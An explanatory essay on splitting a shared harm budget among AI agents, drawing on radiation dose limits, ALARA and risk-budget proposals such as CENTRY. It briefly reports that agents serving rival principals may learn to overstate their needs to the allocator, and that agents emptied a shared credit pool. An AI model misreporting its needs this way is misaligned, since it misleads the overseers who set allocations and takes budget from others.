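# Dividing a shared budget of cumulative harm among cooperating AI agents

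## What a shared harm budget is and why it must be divided

A shared harm budget is a ceiling on the total harm, or the total probability of harm, that a group of AI agents may cause over a stated period. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions without a person approving each one. A single agent might leak a little private data, permanently lose a little money or add a little load to a power grid, and a limit on that agent alone may be enough. When many agents act in the same place, their small harms add up, and somebody has to limit the total. Radiation protection has dealt with a similar problem for decades, since several sources can expose one person under a single dose limit. Research on AI agents took up the problem later and largely separately.

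In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a separate program for each building in a district to run its energy devices and keep its occupants comfortable, while one cap applies to the district's combined demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the district has three buildings and can supply 300 units of electricity over an evening without strain, and that each building's own connection permits 120. On a hot evening, all three programs run the cooling hard and draw 120 units each. Their combined demand is 360 units, which is 60 more than the district can supply without strain, even though no building has exceeded its own limit.

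Individual limits keep the total within the ceiling only if they add up to no more than the ceiling. Limiting each building to 100 units works for that reason, and it already divides the ceiling equally. But an equal division may be a bad one. If one building is empty that evening, its program has 100 units it doesn't need while people next door overheat. The cap of 300 rules out a total of 360, but it allows 60, 120 and 120 as well as 100 each. Cao and colleagues make the same point with two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Either robot can prevent a collision by giving way. The delay is worse if the loaded robot waits, but the rule against collisions doesn't determine which robot should wait.

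If a shared ceiling on harm is left undivided, it goes to whichever agents draw on it first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an organisation that gives its agents a fixed pool of credits for an outside software service and refills it daily. No agent has a reason to limit its use, so the pool runs out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few credits.

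A charge is the amount that one action takes out of the budget, set by an estimate of the harm the action may do. An allocation is the part of the budget that one agent may use, and the allocator is the person, rule or program that divides the budget. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A group overdraws when it causes more total harm than the budget allows.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) bases the charge for an action on the loss that would remain after every available refund, repair or cancellation, so a draft order that the buyer can cancel uses far less of the budget than a signed long-term contract. Since nobody knows that loss in advance, the charge is a high quantile of it, for instance the amount that the loss would exceed in only one case out of twenty. Each agent has an allocation nested within those of its workflow and the organisation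 that owns both, and an action goes ahead only if all three have room for it. An access rule settles whether an agent may take an action at all, but a budget can block a permitted action because of what other agents have already used. It can therefore stop a fleet of purchasing agents from jointly overdrawing the budget even when each is inside its own cap. A short budget period restrains sudden bursts, but a long one is needed to restrain slow campaigns.

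A shared budget works best for harms that add up, but not all harms do. In the experiments of *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent holds a table with only part of the information. For example, one table links customer numbers to names, and another links the same numbers to products. Neither is sensitive alone, but anyone who obtains both can work out who bought what. Deducting a fixed amount from the budget for each answer misses this, because the harm of the second answer depends on whether somebody already has the first. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, rates this kind of leak as the one that step-by-step controls address least. Collisions are also hard to budget for. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common cost can be split into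 one cost per agent when each unsafe event depends on only one agent, but a collision depends on where two agents are at once. A budget can still cover such harms if the amount deducted for an action depends on what the other agents have done.

### Expected harm and the probability of catastrophe

A ceiling can apply to the expected sum of many small harms or to the probability that any catastrophe happens at all. The first is the usual choice in safe reinforcement learning, the field that trains programs by trial and reward while limiting some cost. If c_t is the harm at step t, the constraint is

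E[ Σ γ^t · c_t ] ≤ d,

where d is the budget and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later harm count for less. The second has the form Pr(catastrophe) ≤ δ, with δ a small number.

Kushwaha and colleagues show that the first form can nearly express the second. A designer can set the harm to 1 at the moment the system enters a failed state it cannot leave, and to 0 at every other moment. With γ at 1, the sum is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if not, so its expected value is the probability of catastrophe. A γ below 1 makes this inexact by giving later catastrophes less weight. At 0.99, a catastrophe at the hundredth step counts as only 0.37 of one, so a designer who cares equally about the whole period should set γ to 1.

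The agents' expected harms add up exactly to the group's expected harm, whether or not their failures are related, but the sum of their probabilities of causing a catastrophe is only an upper bound on the chance that at least one does. Take three agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.97%. If one shared fault sets off all three together, it is 1%, and if no two can fail in the same period, it is 3%. An allocator that hands out shares of the probability ceiling δ adding up to δ therefore keeps the group within that ceiling however the failures are related, though it may be stricter than it needs to be.

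Expected harm has the opposite weakness. Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of doing a million dollars of damage. The expected total is a million dollars whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of losing ten million dollars or more is below one in ten million, but if one shared fault causes them all, there is a 1% chance of losing a hundred million. Both fleets would use the same amount of an expected-harm budget, which is hard to defend if the owner can survive losing one million dollars but not a hundred million. For such cases, Kushwaha and colleagues list constraints on the tail of the loss distribution, such as a limit on the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, and note that these often do not fit the simple additive form.

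Charges for frequent small harms are also easier to check than charges for a small chance of catastrophe. Frequent harms leave a record that an allocator can compare with the charges. But a year without a catastrophe is about as likely under a yearly risk of one in a thousand as under one in ten thousand, so charges against a probability budget have to rely on a model of the danger, and the allocator can correct them only slowly from experience.

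### Allowance, penalty and blame

Research on shared harm covers dividing three things, each at a different time. Before the agents act, an allocator can divide the allowance by giving each agent i an amount b_i, with the amounts adding up to no more than the budget. A check at the point of action then stops any agent that has used up its amount.

During training, it can divide the penalty. The usual method subtracts from each agent's reward a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for every unit of harm that the group causes. The training program raises λ when total harm is above the budget and lowers it when the total is below. Cao and colleagues keep this common price and split its weight. Each of the N agents receives a responsibility share ρ_i, the shares add up to 1, and agent i trains on

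reward_i − N · λ · ρ_i · (harm caused by the group).

With equal shares of 1/N, the formula reduces to the usual method. Changing the shares changes neither the budget nor the original rewards that the researchers use to judge the result.

A larger share of the penalty works like a smaller allowance. Suppose an agent produces value 4·√b by causing b units of harm and incurs a penalty of 1 per unit. It gains from each further unit until the extra value, 2/√b, falls to 1 at b = 4. If its share doubles while λ stays fixed, the penalty becomes 2 per unit and the agent stops at b = 1. In the full scheme, λ then readjusts, and the other agents can use the part of the budget that this one gives up. Unlike an allowance, which the agent cannot exceed, a penalty is only an incentive, and Kushwaha and colleagues warn that agents trained with penalties may break the limit before training has settled.

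Methods differ in how they decide which agent should carry the larger share. Cao and colleagues choose the shares that maximize the sum of all agents' rewards, which tends to put the burden on the agents that lose the least reward by giving way. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the penalty for a violation according to how strongly each agent's behaviour affects a shared safety requirement. These two principles can conflict, because an agent with great influence over an accident may also lose the most reward by avoiding it. *SafeDiSTL* also distinguishes its task from that of run-time safety filters, which divide the duty to avoid a collision among robots already in motion. That duty is more like an allowance than a penalty.

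After harm has occurred, only blame is left to divide. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. If blame depends on how far a person could have changed the outcome, every fisherman is nearly blameless, although the group plainly is not. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assess the group's blame by how difficult it would have been for its members to coordinate. They then divide that blame with the Shapley value, a formula that averages what each member adds to every possible subgroup. The example also contains a harm budget, since nine fishermen could have overfished without killing the stock, and the lake's biology does not determine which nine.

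Assigning blame after harm occurs is a poor substitute for dividing the budget in advance. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that fall short of their best achievable result and divide the shortfall among the members as blame. They show that the Shapley value can assign an agent more blame after it switches to behaviour that improves the team's result. Other rules avoid this but can assign more total blame than the shortfall. Reid and colleagues add that some harms have no decisive step because they come from many individually reasonable actions, and they recommend settling who is accountable beforehand. An allocation partly settles this. If an agent exceeded its allocation, investigators can start with that agent. If every agent stayed within its allocation and the group still exceeded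 the budget, they should examine the charges or the allocator.

### One team or several principals

How hard it is to divide a budget depends a good deal on whom the agents serve. In a fully cooperative team, all agents share one reward, so an agent that exaggerated its needs would lower its own reward by taking budget from a teammate that could have used it better. The allocator may still lack information, but no agent has a reason to mislead it.

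That changes when the agents serve different principals under one ceiling. Each principal benefits from what its own agent does with its allocation, while the effects of a shortage fall mostly on others. If the allocator gives more to whoever reports the greater need, a principal gains when its agent overstates its need. Reid and colleagues list this among the failures to expect between organisations, and stress that an agent may develop this strategy while running, without instruction from its principal. They also doubt that voluntary restraint would last, because an organisation whose agents hold back loses out to those whose agents do not.

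Agents with the same owner can still have different objectives. The agents that emptied the pool of credits all belonged to one organisation, but each was pursuing its own task. In the setting of Cao and colleagues, each agent also has its own reward, but the training program reads those rewards directly and aims to maximise their sum, so there is no report to falsify. Agents have a motive to misstate their needs when their objectives are separate and the allocator has to rely on what they or their principals tell it.

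### Three agents and fourteen units

A small example can be used to compare methods of division. An allocator must divide 14 units of harm budget among three agents. An agent given b units produces value a·√b, where a is 1 for the first agent, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The square root gives diminishing returns, so an agent produces twice as much value with four units as with one, and three times as much with nine. The example assumes that the agents' harms add up and that no agent's value depends on what the others receive. Both assumptions make the problem easier than it is in reality, as collisions and combined leaks show.

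The equal split gives each agent 14/3, or about 4.67 units. The square root of 4.67 is about 2.16, which gives the following results.

| Agent | a | Allocation | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.67 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.67 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.67 | 6.48 |
| Total | | 14 | 12.96 |

To divide the budget equally, the allocator needs to know only how many agents there are. No agent can gain by lying about a, because the calculation doesn't use it. For the same reason, agent 1 gets the same share of the harm budget as agent 3, even though agent 3 produces three times as much value with it. If the agents serve different principals, a principal can also exploit the rule by entering two agents instead of one, which secures two of four shares, or 7 units instead of 4.67.

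## Radiation protection in practice: dividing a dose limit among sources

Radiation regulators set a ceiling for each source rather than simply splitting a dose limit equally among the sources that share it. Nearly all regulators build on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. Its general recommendations, Publication 103 (2007), put a dose limit on each person and a dose constraint on each source. The limit is the most radiation a person may receive from all regulated sources combined in a given period. The constraint is a lower ceiling on the dose a person may receive from one source, such as a power station or a hospital.

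The limit alone would be hard for an operator to apply, because it covers a person's exposure from all sources. The operator of a power station can measure what the station discharges, but not what its neighbours receive from a hospital upstream. ICRP concedes that it is usually impossible to assess a person's total exposure, especially for members of the public. The total is easier to establish for workers, because their employer usually knows about every relevant source. A constraint lets each operator check its own data against a number.

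### Limits on people and constraints on sources

Dose is measured in sieverts, which weight the energy that radiation deposits in the body by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the tissue. Most regulated doses are at most a few thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). A flight across the United States delivers about 0.035 mSv, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources combined.

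ICRP recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for members of the public, not counting natural background or their own medical treatment. For workers, it recommends an average of no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, with no single year above 50. The United States has the same public limit but allows workers 50 mSv every year, though its Department of Energy uses 20. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that these US limits would stay in place under a current proposal to drop ALARA, the rule that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

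The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the main guidance on constraints for a single source in *Regulatory Control of Radioactive Discharges to the Environment* (2018). It advises regulators to choose a value from 0.1 mSv to just under 1 mSv a year, and mentions 0.3 mSv as a suitable default. According to the European Nuclear Society's *30 millirem concept*, Germany uses 0.3 mSv for nuclear facilities' discharges into air or water, but treats it as a strict limit.

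| Ceiling | What it covers | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worker limit, ICRP | One worker, all regulated sources | 20 mSv on average over five years, at most 50 in any year |
| Public limit, ICRP | One member of the public, all regulated sources | 1 mSv |
| Public constraint, IAEA | One member of the public, one source | 0.1 to just under 1 mSv; default 0.3 |
| German discharge limit | Discharges of a nuclear facility to air or water | 0.3 mSv |

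Let D(s, p) be the dose that source s gives person p in a year, L the dose limit and C_s the constraint on source s. The limit and the constraints then require

Σ_s D(s, p) ≤ L for every person p,

D(s, p) ≤ C_s for every source s and every person p.

A regulator can make sure that the constraints protect the limit by choosing them so that

Σ_s C_s + R ≤ L,

where R is a reserve for sources that the regulator doesn't know about or that don't exist yet. This is stricter than necessary if the people most exposed to one source live far from the others. Ten power stations spread along a coast could each have a constraint of 0.3 mSv, or 3 mSv in all, without bringing anyone near the limit of 1 mSv. Regulators apply each constraint to a "representative person", a usually hypothetical resident with the typical habits of the few people whom the source exposes most, such as where they live and what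 local food they eat.

ICRP relies on something like this spread. It considers the objection that separate ceilings for each source may not protect a person with many sources nearby, and answers that one source will generally dominate. That presumption depends on where the sources are and can be wrong. Three sources that each reach the default of 0.3 mSv would leave a person under the limit, but a fourth would bring the total to 1.2 mSv. IAEA therefore advises lower constraints where several facilities share a site or an area, and accepts a higher one for, say, an isolated uranium mine.

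Besides limiting the combined dose from several sources, constraints are meant to make the distribution of dose fairer among the people exposed. ICRP introduced them in 1990 because the plan with the best balance of costs and benefits for society as a whole may expose a few people to far more radiation than the average. Whether operators get fair shares of the limit is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse when the sources are AI agents whose principals want larger allocations.

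### Who sets a constraint, and what happens above it

For public exposure, the government or its regulator sets the constraint or approves one that the applicant proposes. For workers, the operator usually sets it. Large operators can draw on their own experience, while smaller ones may need outside guidance. Contractors who move from plant to plant could exceed the dose limit even if every plant stayed within its own constraint. ICRP asks their employers and the plant operators to cooperate and to take earlier doses into account.

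The IAEA describes how a regulator turns a dose constraint, which is a planning figure, into an enforceable discharge limit. The regulator specifies the constraint for the new facility. The applicant predicts what the facility will discharge and how the discharges will reach people, looks for reasonable ways to reduce the discharges, and estimates the dose to the representative person. If the regulator accepts the models and the reductions, it sets a discharge limit that corresponds to a dose below the constraint but slightly above the expected dose, which leaves some room for ordinary variation. Once the facility is running, the operator has to show that it complies with the discharge limit.

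If the predicted dose is above the constraint, the applicant has to change the plan or persuade the regulator that the constraint is wrong. Under the IAEA guidance, exceeding the dose limit is an infraction, but exceeding a constraint during operation is not in itself one. When a constraint is exceeded, ICRP calls for a review of whether the operator has done what it reasonably can, whether the constraint was appropriate and whether further reductions make sense. It stresses that a constraint is not a boundary between safe and dangerous doses.

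An operator that stays well below its constraint isn't entitled to the difference. If the constraint is 0.30 mSv and the expected dose is 0.05 mSv, the discharge limit might correspond to 0.07 mSv, and the operator can't use the other 0.23 mSv or sell it to another plant. The IAEA's procedure has no step for transferring unused room from one source to another. But the regulator can use that room, since it considers the doses from existing and foreseeable facilities whenever it sets a constraint for a new one.

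Unused parts of a dose limit can be moved more freely between years than between sources. Under the averaging rule, a worker who receives 5 mSv a year for three years may receive 50 mSv in the fourth and 35 mSv in the fifth, for a five-year total of exactly 100 mSv.

### Three sites and a reserve

In a hypothetical town with invented numbers, a power station, a waste-treatment plant and a hospital expose the same residents to radiation. The public limit is 1 mSv a year. The regulator holds back 0.30 mSv, with 0.10 for distant or unknown sources and 0.20 for possible future sites. That leaves 0.70 mSv for the three existing sites.

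An equal split would give each source about 0.23 mSv. The waste plant can't get below 0.25 mSv at reasonable cost, while the hospital needs much less. The IAEA warns against automatically dividing a constraint by the number of facilities on a site. The regulator in this example sets different constraints for different sources.

| | Constraint (mSv) | Expected dose (mSv) | Dose at the discharge limit (mSv) |
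|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Waste-treatment plant | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Hospital | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Reserve | 0.30 | | |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

If all three sites discharge as much as they are allowed and unknown sources add the full 0.10 mSv set aside for them, a resident receives 0.56 mSv. If a research reactor then applies to open nearby, the regulator can give it the 0.20 mSv held back for later sites. That would leave nothing held back for a fifth site, but the regulator could still make room by cutting the power station's constraint from 0.25 to 0.10 mSv. The station would not have to reduce its discharges, because its discharge limit already keeps the dose to 0.08 mSv. If the regulator had given the whole 1 mSv to the first three sites, it would have had to cut an existing constraint for every new site, and an unknown source could have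 taken residents over the limit while every known site kept within its constraint.

Some discharges deliver a dose for years. Suppose that each year's discharge from a site gives a resident 0.02 mSv in that year and in each of the following 19. The resident's annual dose rises from 0.02 mSv in the first year to 0.40 mSv in the twentieth. Planners can foresee this by calculating the dose commitment, which is the total dose that one year's discharge will deliver. Here it is also 0.40 mSv. Where planners can't predict the build-up reliably, ICRP suggests a constraint of about 0.1 mSv a year on the long-lived part of the dose.

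### Agents as sources

In the analogy with AI, each agent corresponds to a source, the people the agents affect to the exposed population, and the allocator to the regulator. An agent's allocation resembles a dose constraint because it is part of a larger limit and the allocator sets it in advance, taking the other agents into account. If a program blocks any action that would take the agent over its allocation, the allocation works more like a discharge limit, which the operator has to obey.

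Keeping a reserve also works well for AI agents. Take the three agents that share a harm budget of 14 units. If the allocator holds back 2 units and splits the other 12 equally, each agent gets 4. The agents then produce values of 2, 4 and 6, or 12 in total, compared with 12.96 when the allocator splits all 14 units equally. The reserve reduces the total value by about 7%, but it allows a fourth agent that nobody had counted to cause 2 units of harm without the group exceeding the budget.

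But a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, whereas a new reactor takes years to plan and build. No reasonable reserve would last long if every copy could draw on it. An allocator could require new copies to share the allocation of the agent or principal that started them, and keep the reserve for agents that arrive from outside. That rule would also stop a principal from entering two agents to get two shares of an equal split.

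A dose limit also differs from a harm budget in that it applies to each person separately. A thousand people who each receive 0.9 mSv are all within the limit, however large their combined dose. A harm budget caps the total harm the agents cause, so it is closer to a limit on collective dose, the sum of individual doses over a group. An allocator that copied the dose limit literally would cap the harm to each customer or user and would need a separate cap on the total.

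Treating sources one at a time works only if the effect of one source's dose doesn't depend on the doses from other sources. ICRP explains that this holds as long as the total stays well below the level at which radiation directly damages tissue. It doesn't hold for the data leaks and collisions in the previous section.

The most serious difference is that dose has a measured unit and most AI harms have none. Instruments can measure discharges, models can convert them to millisieverts, and a regulator can estimate what a millisievert does to a person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that 1 mSv every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Pappas reports that some researchers consider this estimate too low, but they can dispute it because everyone agrees on what it refers to. No comparable quantity covers a leaked medical record, a deleted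 database and a misleading answer. The analogy is much stronger for the few AI harms that have natural units, such as money lost or the electricity demand in the district that Cao and colleagues studied.

Harm is also hard to forecast. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered whether developers should set explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from their most capable systems. They judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone, and recommended that the limits inform decisions without determining them. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured numerical risk tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling where numerical estimates are inadequate. Neither position rules out a harm budget, but both make it hard to defend stopping an agent for exceeding its allocation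 by 2%.

Radiation protection has the same problem with accidents. Because an accident may never happen, ICRP limits a probability instead of a dose. It multiplies the yearly chance of receiving the dose by the chance that the dose would eventually be fatal, and compares the result with a risk constraint of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public or 2 in 10,000 for workers. For example, if an accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would give a nearby resident a dose with a 1 in 20 chance of being fatal, the product is 1 in 200,000, which is within the public constraint. These constraints are the nearest counterpart to a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. But ICRP urges caution when many different events could start an accident, because nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Budgets for rare AI harms resemble these risk constraints more than they resemble the well-measured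 control of routine discharges.

### Risk budgets already proposed for AI

The most developed recent proposal divides the budget among the parts of one system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a program that monitors a deployed AI system and intervenes to keep its estimated risk within bounds. They define risk R as expected harm and divide it among datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M), each with its own budget:

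R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M,

B = B_D + B_H + B_M.

Suppose the budgets are 4, 2 and 8 units and the estimated risks are 5, 1 and 7. The total risk of 13 is within the overall budget of 14, but the datasets' risk of 5 exceeds their budget of 4. Banerjee and Raju point out that one component's unused budget can hide another's excess in this way, so they require every component to stay within its own budget. This resembles radiation protection, where a site may not discharge more just because another site discharges less.

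The first equation is only approximate. A flawed dataset may do little harm until a particular model is trained on it, and no calculation can determine with certainty how much of the resulting harm belongs to each. Banerjee and Raju call the split operational and don't claim that the components cause harm independently. If the true risk could exceed the sum of the three estimates by 2 units, that sum must be at most 12 to keep the total within 14. This 2-unit margin works like a regulator's reserve, although it covers errors in the division rather than unknown sources.

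The monitoring program observes the system's inputs and actions, not the three risks themselves. It infers from these which component is probably responsible for unexpected behaviour, and can then restrict or reconfigure the system's data, hardware or models. It can learn to make this inference from past cases in which experiments, audits or incident investigations provide evidence of the cause. The aim is to keep all three components within budget over a set number of future steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees of this kind, assuming among other things that the program accurately estimates the probability of a violation and has interventions that can prevent one. Someone must still define the harm and choose the budgets for each field of use, so the problem of the missing unit remains.

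Banerjee and Raju mention interactions among several AI systems only to say that further components could represent them. An allocator could in principle replace datasets, hardware and models with agents 1, 2 and 3, but would then have to infer from shared outcomes which agent caused the risk. A radiation regulator has an easier task because it can monitor each site's discharges separately.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting* is a page on the Delegation Risk Framework, a website that draws on older industries for ways to divide risk. Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote most of the site over a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude. Gooen warns in *About This Site* that some figures and citations may be wrong and that nobody has tested the framework at scale, so the site is best read as a source of ideas.

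Gooen replaces the missing unit with dollars. If a task has a 0.1% chance of leaking data worth $50,000, its delegation risk is $50. In the site's *5-Minute Introduction*, a chat assistant has three parts with monthly risks of $5, $50 and $1, and the total of $56 is well within a budget of $500. Each figure depends on someone's estimate of the probability and dollar value of the harm.

*Quantified Risk Budgeting* recommends Euler allocation, a method from finance, for dividing a total risk R among its parts. Each part's share is x_i · ∂R/∂x_i, the size of the part times the rate at which risk rises as the part grows. The shares add up to R as long as doubling every part doubles the risk. If R = √(x₁² + x₂²) and the parts have sizes 3 and 4, the total risk is 5 and the shares are 1.8 and 3.2. This method isn't needed for doses because they add up directly.

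Gooen also borrows fault trees, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to set a target for each part of a system from a target for the whole. Suppose the target is a failure probability of one in a million. If the failure of any one of four parts would cause disaster, each may fail with a quarter of that probability. If disaster requires two independent parts to fail together, each may fail with probability one in a thousand. One in a thousand is far too high for two AI agents that run on the same model and fail for the same reason.

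Neither Banerjee and Raju nor Gooen's page uses the division of a dose limit among sources as a model for dividing a budget among agents. Mohammadi's nested allocations are closer, but they are hard caps that take effect only when an agent acts. A dose constraint shapes the design of a source before anyone switches it on. The AI counterpart would be a ceiling on predicted harm that a developer had to meet before deploying an agent alongside others.

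## Radiation protection in practice: going below the limit and adding up doses

Most radiation workers in the United States receive far less than the dose limit allows. Of the people monitored at commercial reactors in 2022, 58% received no measurable dose and nobody received more than 30 mSv, against a limit of 50. At Department of Energy sites in 2023, only 22% of monitored staff had a measurable dose, and those doses averaged 0.5 mSv. In an Idaho National Laboratory report, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) attribute these low doses to ALARA, the rule that operators keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because no comparable group of American plants operated without the rule.

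A limit that permits 10 mSv gives an operator no reason to reduce a worker's dose from 10 mSv to 5. ALARA requires the operator to look for ways to reduce doses and to adopt the reasonable ones, but it doesn't set a dose that the operator must reach. *Optimization of Radiation Protection* (2019), a practical guidebook from the European ALARA Network, calls ALARA "an obligation of means, and not an obligation of results".

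### The price of a person-sievert

The guidebook describes ALARA as a procedure. Planners first estimate how much dose a job will give, to whom, where and when. They list the protective measures that might help and rule out any that are not feasible. They estimate the dose each remaining measure would save, its cost and its other effects, then rank the measures and choose. Finally, they check whether the choice would change under different assumptions and use measurements from the job to improve the next plan. The effort should be in proportion to the initial dose and the likely saving.

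To decide where to stop, planners can put a price on a group's collective dose. Its unit is the person-sievert, which is what a thousand people receive if each gets 1 mSv. If S is the collective dose, X the cost of protection and α the money value of avoiding one person-sievert, the best plan minimizes

X + α · S.

Planners therefore keep adding measures as long as the next one costs no more than α for each person-sievert it prevents. The price α is fixed in advance, unlike a shadow price, which depends on how scarce the budget is.

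The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a value of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. A rem is an older unit equal to 10 mSv, so this is $520,000 per person-sievert, or $520 per person-millisievert. The NRC gets the $5,200 by multiplying a standard dollar value for preventing one death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, a coefficient the agency also uses, $5,200 implies about $10 million per death prevented.

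Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten workers must repair valves in a room with contaminated pipes. Without extra protection, each would receive 8 mSv, for a collective dose of 80 person-mSv. The planners are considering four protective measures.

| Measure | Dose saved (person-mSv) | Cost | Cost per person-mSv saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the pipes | 30 | $6,000 | $200 |
| Add lead shielding | 20 | $8,000 | $400 |
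| Rehearse on a mock-up | 10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Buy a remote-controlled tool | 12 | $60,000 | $5,000 |

At $520 per person-mSv, the first three measures are worth buying because they cost $19,000 and avoid a dose valued at $31,200. The tool is worth buying only if the planners value a person-mSv at $5,000 or more. The workers receive 20 person-mSv in total, an average of 2 mSv each, although the limit would have let them receive the full 8 mSv.

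Each saving in the table assumes that the measures above it are already in place. Shielding would save more if nobody had flushed the pipes first, so planners can't evaluate each measure separately and add up the results. The rehearsal only narrowly passes the test. If it saved 9 person-mSv instead of 10, it would cost $556 per person-mSv and fail.

Real decisions seldom follow the arithmetic this closely. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), which brings together national professional societies, finds that cost-benefit analysis rarely contributes much to judgements of what is reasonable. The financial side has become less visible as planners have paid more attention to who bears the dose and to the views of those affected. IRPA also wants planners to count every hazard, since a measure that reduces radiation can raise the total risk. For example, workers can be injured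 lifting heavy shielding into place.

IRPA stresses that the option with the lowest dose isn't always the best, but many operators seem to reduce doses further than is worthwhile. The NRC reports that American operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their own benchmarks generally far exceed $5,200 per person-rem. A review commissioned by the British government found that the country's version of ALARA sometimes works as a "ratchet" that requires ever lower doses for negligible benefit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that British dose targets fell in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

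A cut-off dose below which nobody has to look for further reductions would limit this. Past proposals range from 0.01 mSv a year to between 5 and 10% of the relevant limit. IRPA would not expect operators to routinely pursue reductions when doses are at most about a tenth of a limit. But it hesitates to set a number, partly because people might assume that every dose above that number calls for action, and partly because cheap improvements are often available even at low doses.

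### A dose target for an outage

A nuclear plant can apply the same reasoning to a whole maintenance outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling and repairs. Planners estimate the collective dose of each task by multiplying the hours of work by the dose rate at the work site. They then subtract the dose they expect their chosen measures to save, and add up the results to set the target for the outage. The valve repair is one of four tasks in this invented example.

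| Task | Person-hours | Average dose rate (mSv per hour) | Dose without new measures (person-mSv) | Target (person-mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 4,000 | 0.04 | 160 | 150 |
| Steam generator inspection | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 100 |
| Valve repair | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| Scaffolding and insulation | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 80 |
| Total | 5,600 | | 480 | 350 |

The tasks get different shares of the target, and the shares aren't proportional to the hours of work. The inspection takes about 5% of the hours but gets 29% of the target, because it is done where the dose rate is high. The planners also cut the tasks by different percentages. They cut the valve repair by three quarters and refuelling by only a sixteenth, because cheap reductions were available only for the valve repair.

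During the work, supervisors can compare the dose so far with the share of the job completed. If the valve team has received 15 of its 20 person-mSv at the halfway point, it is on course for 30, and the supervisor can look for the cause before the second half begins. The target is a planning figure, so exceeding it is a reason to investigate but breaks no law. The legal limit still applies separately to each worker.

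An outage target closely resembles a shared harm budget because it caps a total. The planners divide it among activities according to what each one needs and how easily it can manage with less. The tasks correspond to agents, and hours multiplied by dose rate corresponds to the charge. But the planners all work for one plant and can inspect each task themselves. A team leader who asked for 60 person-mSv to repair the valves would have to defend the estimate to people who know the dose rate in the room.

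### What a total hides

The collective dose is the same whether one worker receives 20 mSv or twenty workers receive 1 mSv each. A plant can reduce individual doses by bringing in more people, but this may raise the collective dose.

Take a repair that needs ten hours of work at 2 mSv per hour, and suppose that every additional worker spends another quarter of an hour in the radiation getting in, taking over and getting out. With n workers, the collective dose is

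2 · (10 + 0.25 · n) = 20 + 0.5 · n person-mSv.

Five workers would receive 4.5 mSv each, or 22.5 person-mSv together. Forty workers would receive only 1 mSv each, but 40 person-mSv together. If harm is proportional to dose, the larger team has 78% more expected cancers, even though it looks better to anyone who checks only individual doses. A planner who looked only at the total would make the opposite mistake and send in a single worker, who would receive 20.5 mSv.

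One way to balance the two concerns is to charge a higher price for dose that falls on someone who already has a lot. Suppose the plant values each worker's first 2 mSv at $520 per mSv and anything above that at $2,000 per mSv. The dose then costs $30,200 for the team of five and $20,800 for the team of forty. Leaving wages aside, the cheapest choice is a team of fourteen, who receive about 1.9 mSv each and 27 person-mSv in total, at a cost of $14,040. The higher price for large doses is a judgement about fairness, and would make sense even if each millisievert did the same damage.

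Totals can also hide a lasting inequality between groups. Plants hire contract workers for outages, who may do the highest-dose jobs. Suppose the 350 person-mSv in the outage above was distributed as follows.

| Group | People | Collective dose (person-mSv) | Average dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | 180 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Contractors | 130 | 260 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 310 | 350 | 1.1 |

The outage meets its target exactly, but the contractors are 42% of the workforce and receive 74% of the dose. If they work at four such outages in a year, they average 8 mSv each, sixteen times as much as the staff. No single plant would find this annual dose in its own records. IRPA says planners have to consider, among other things, whether the dose is distributed fairly.

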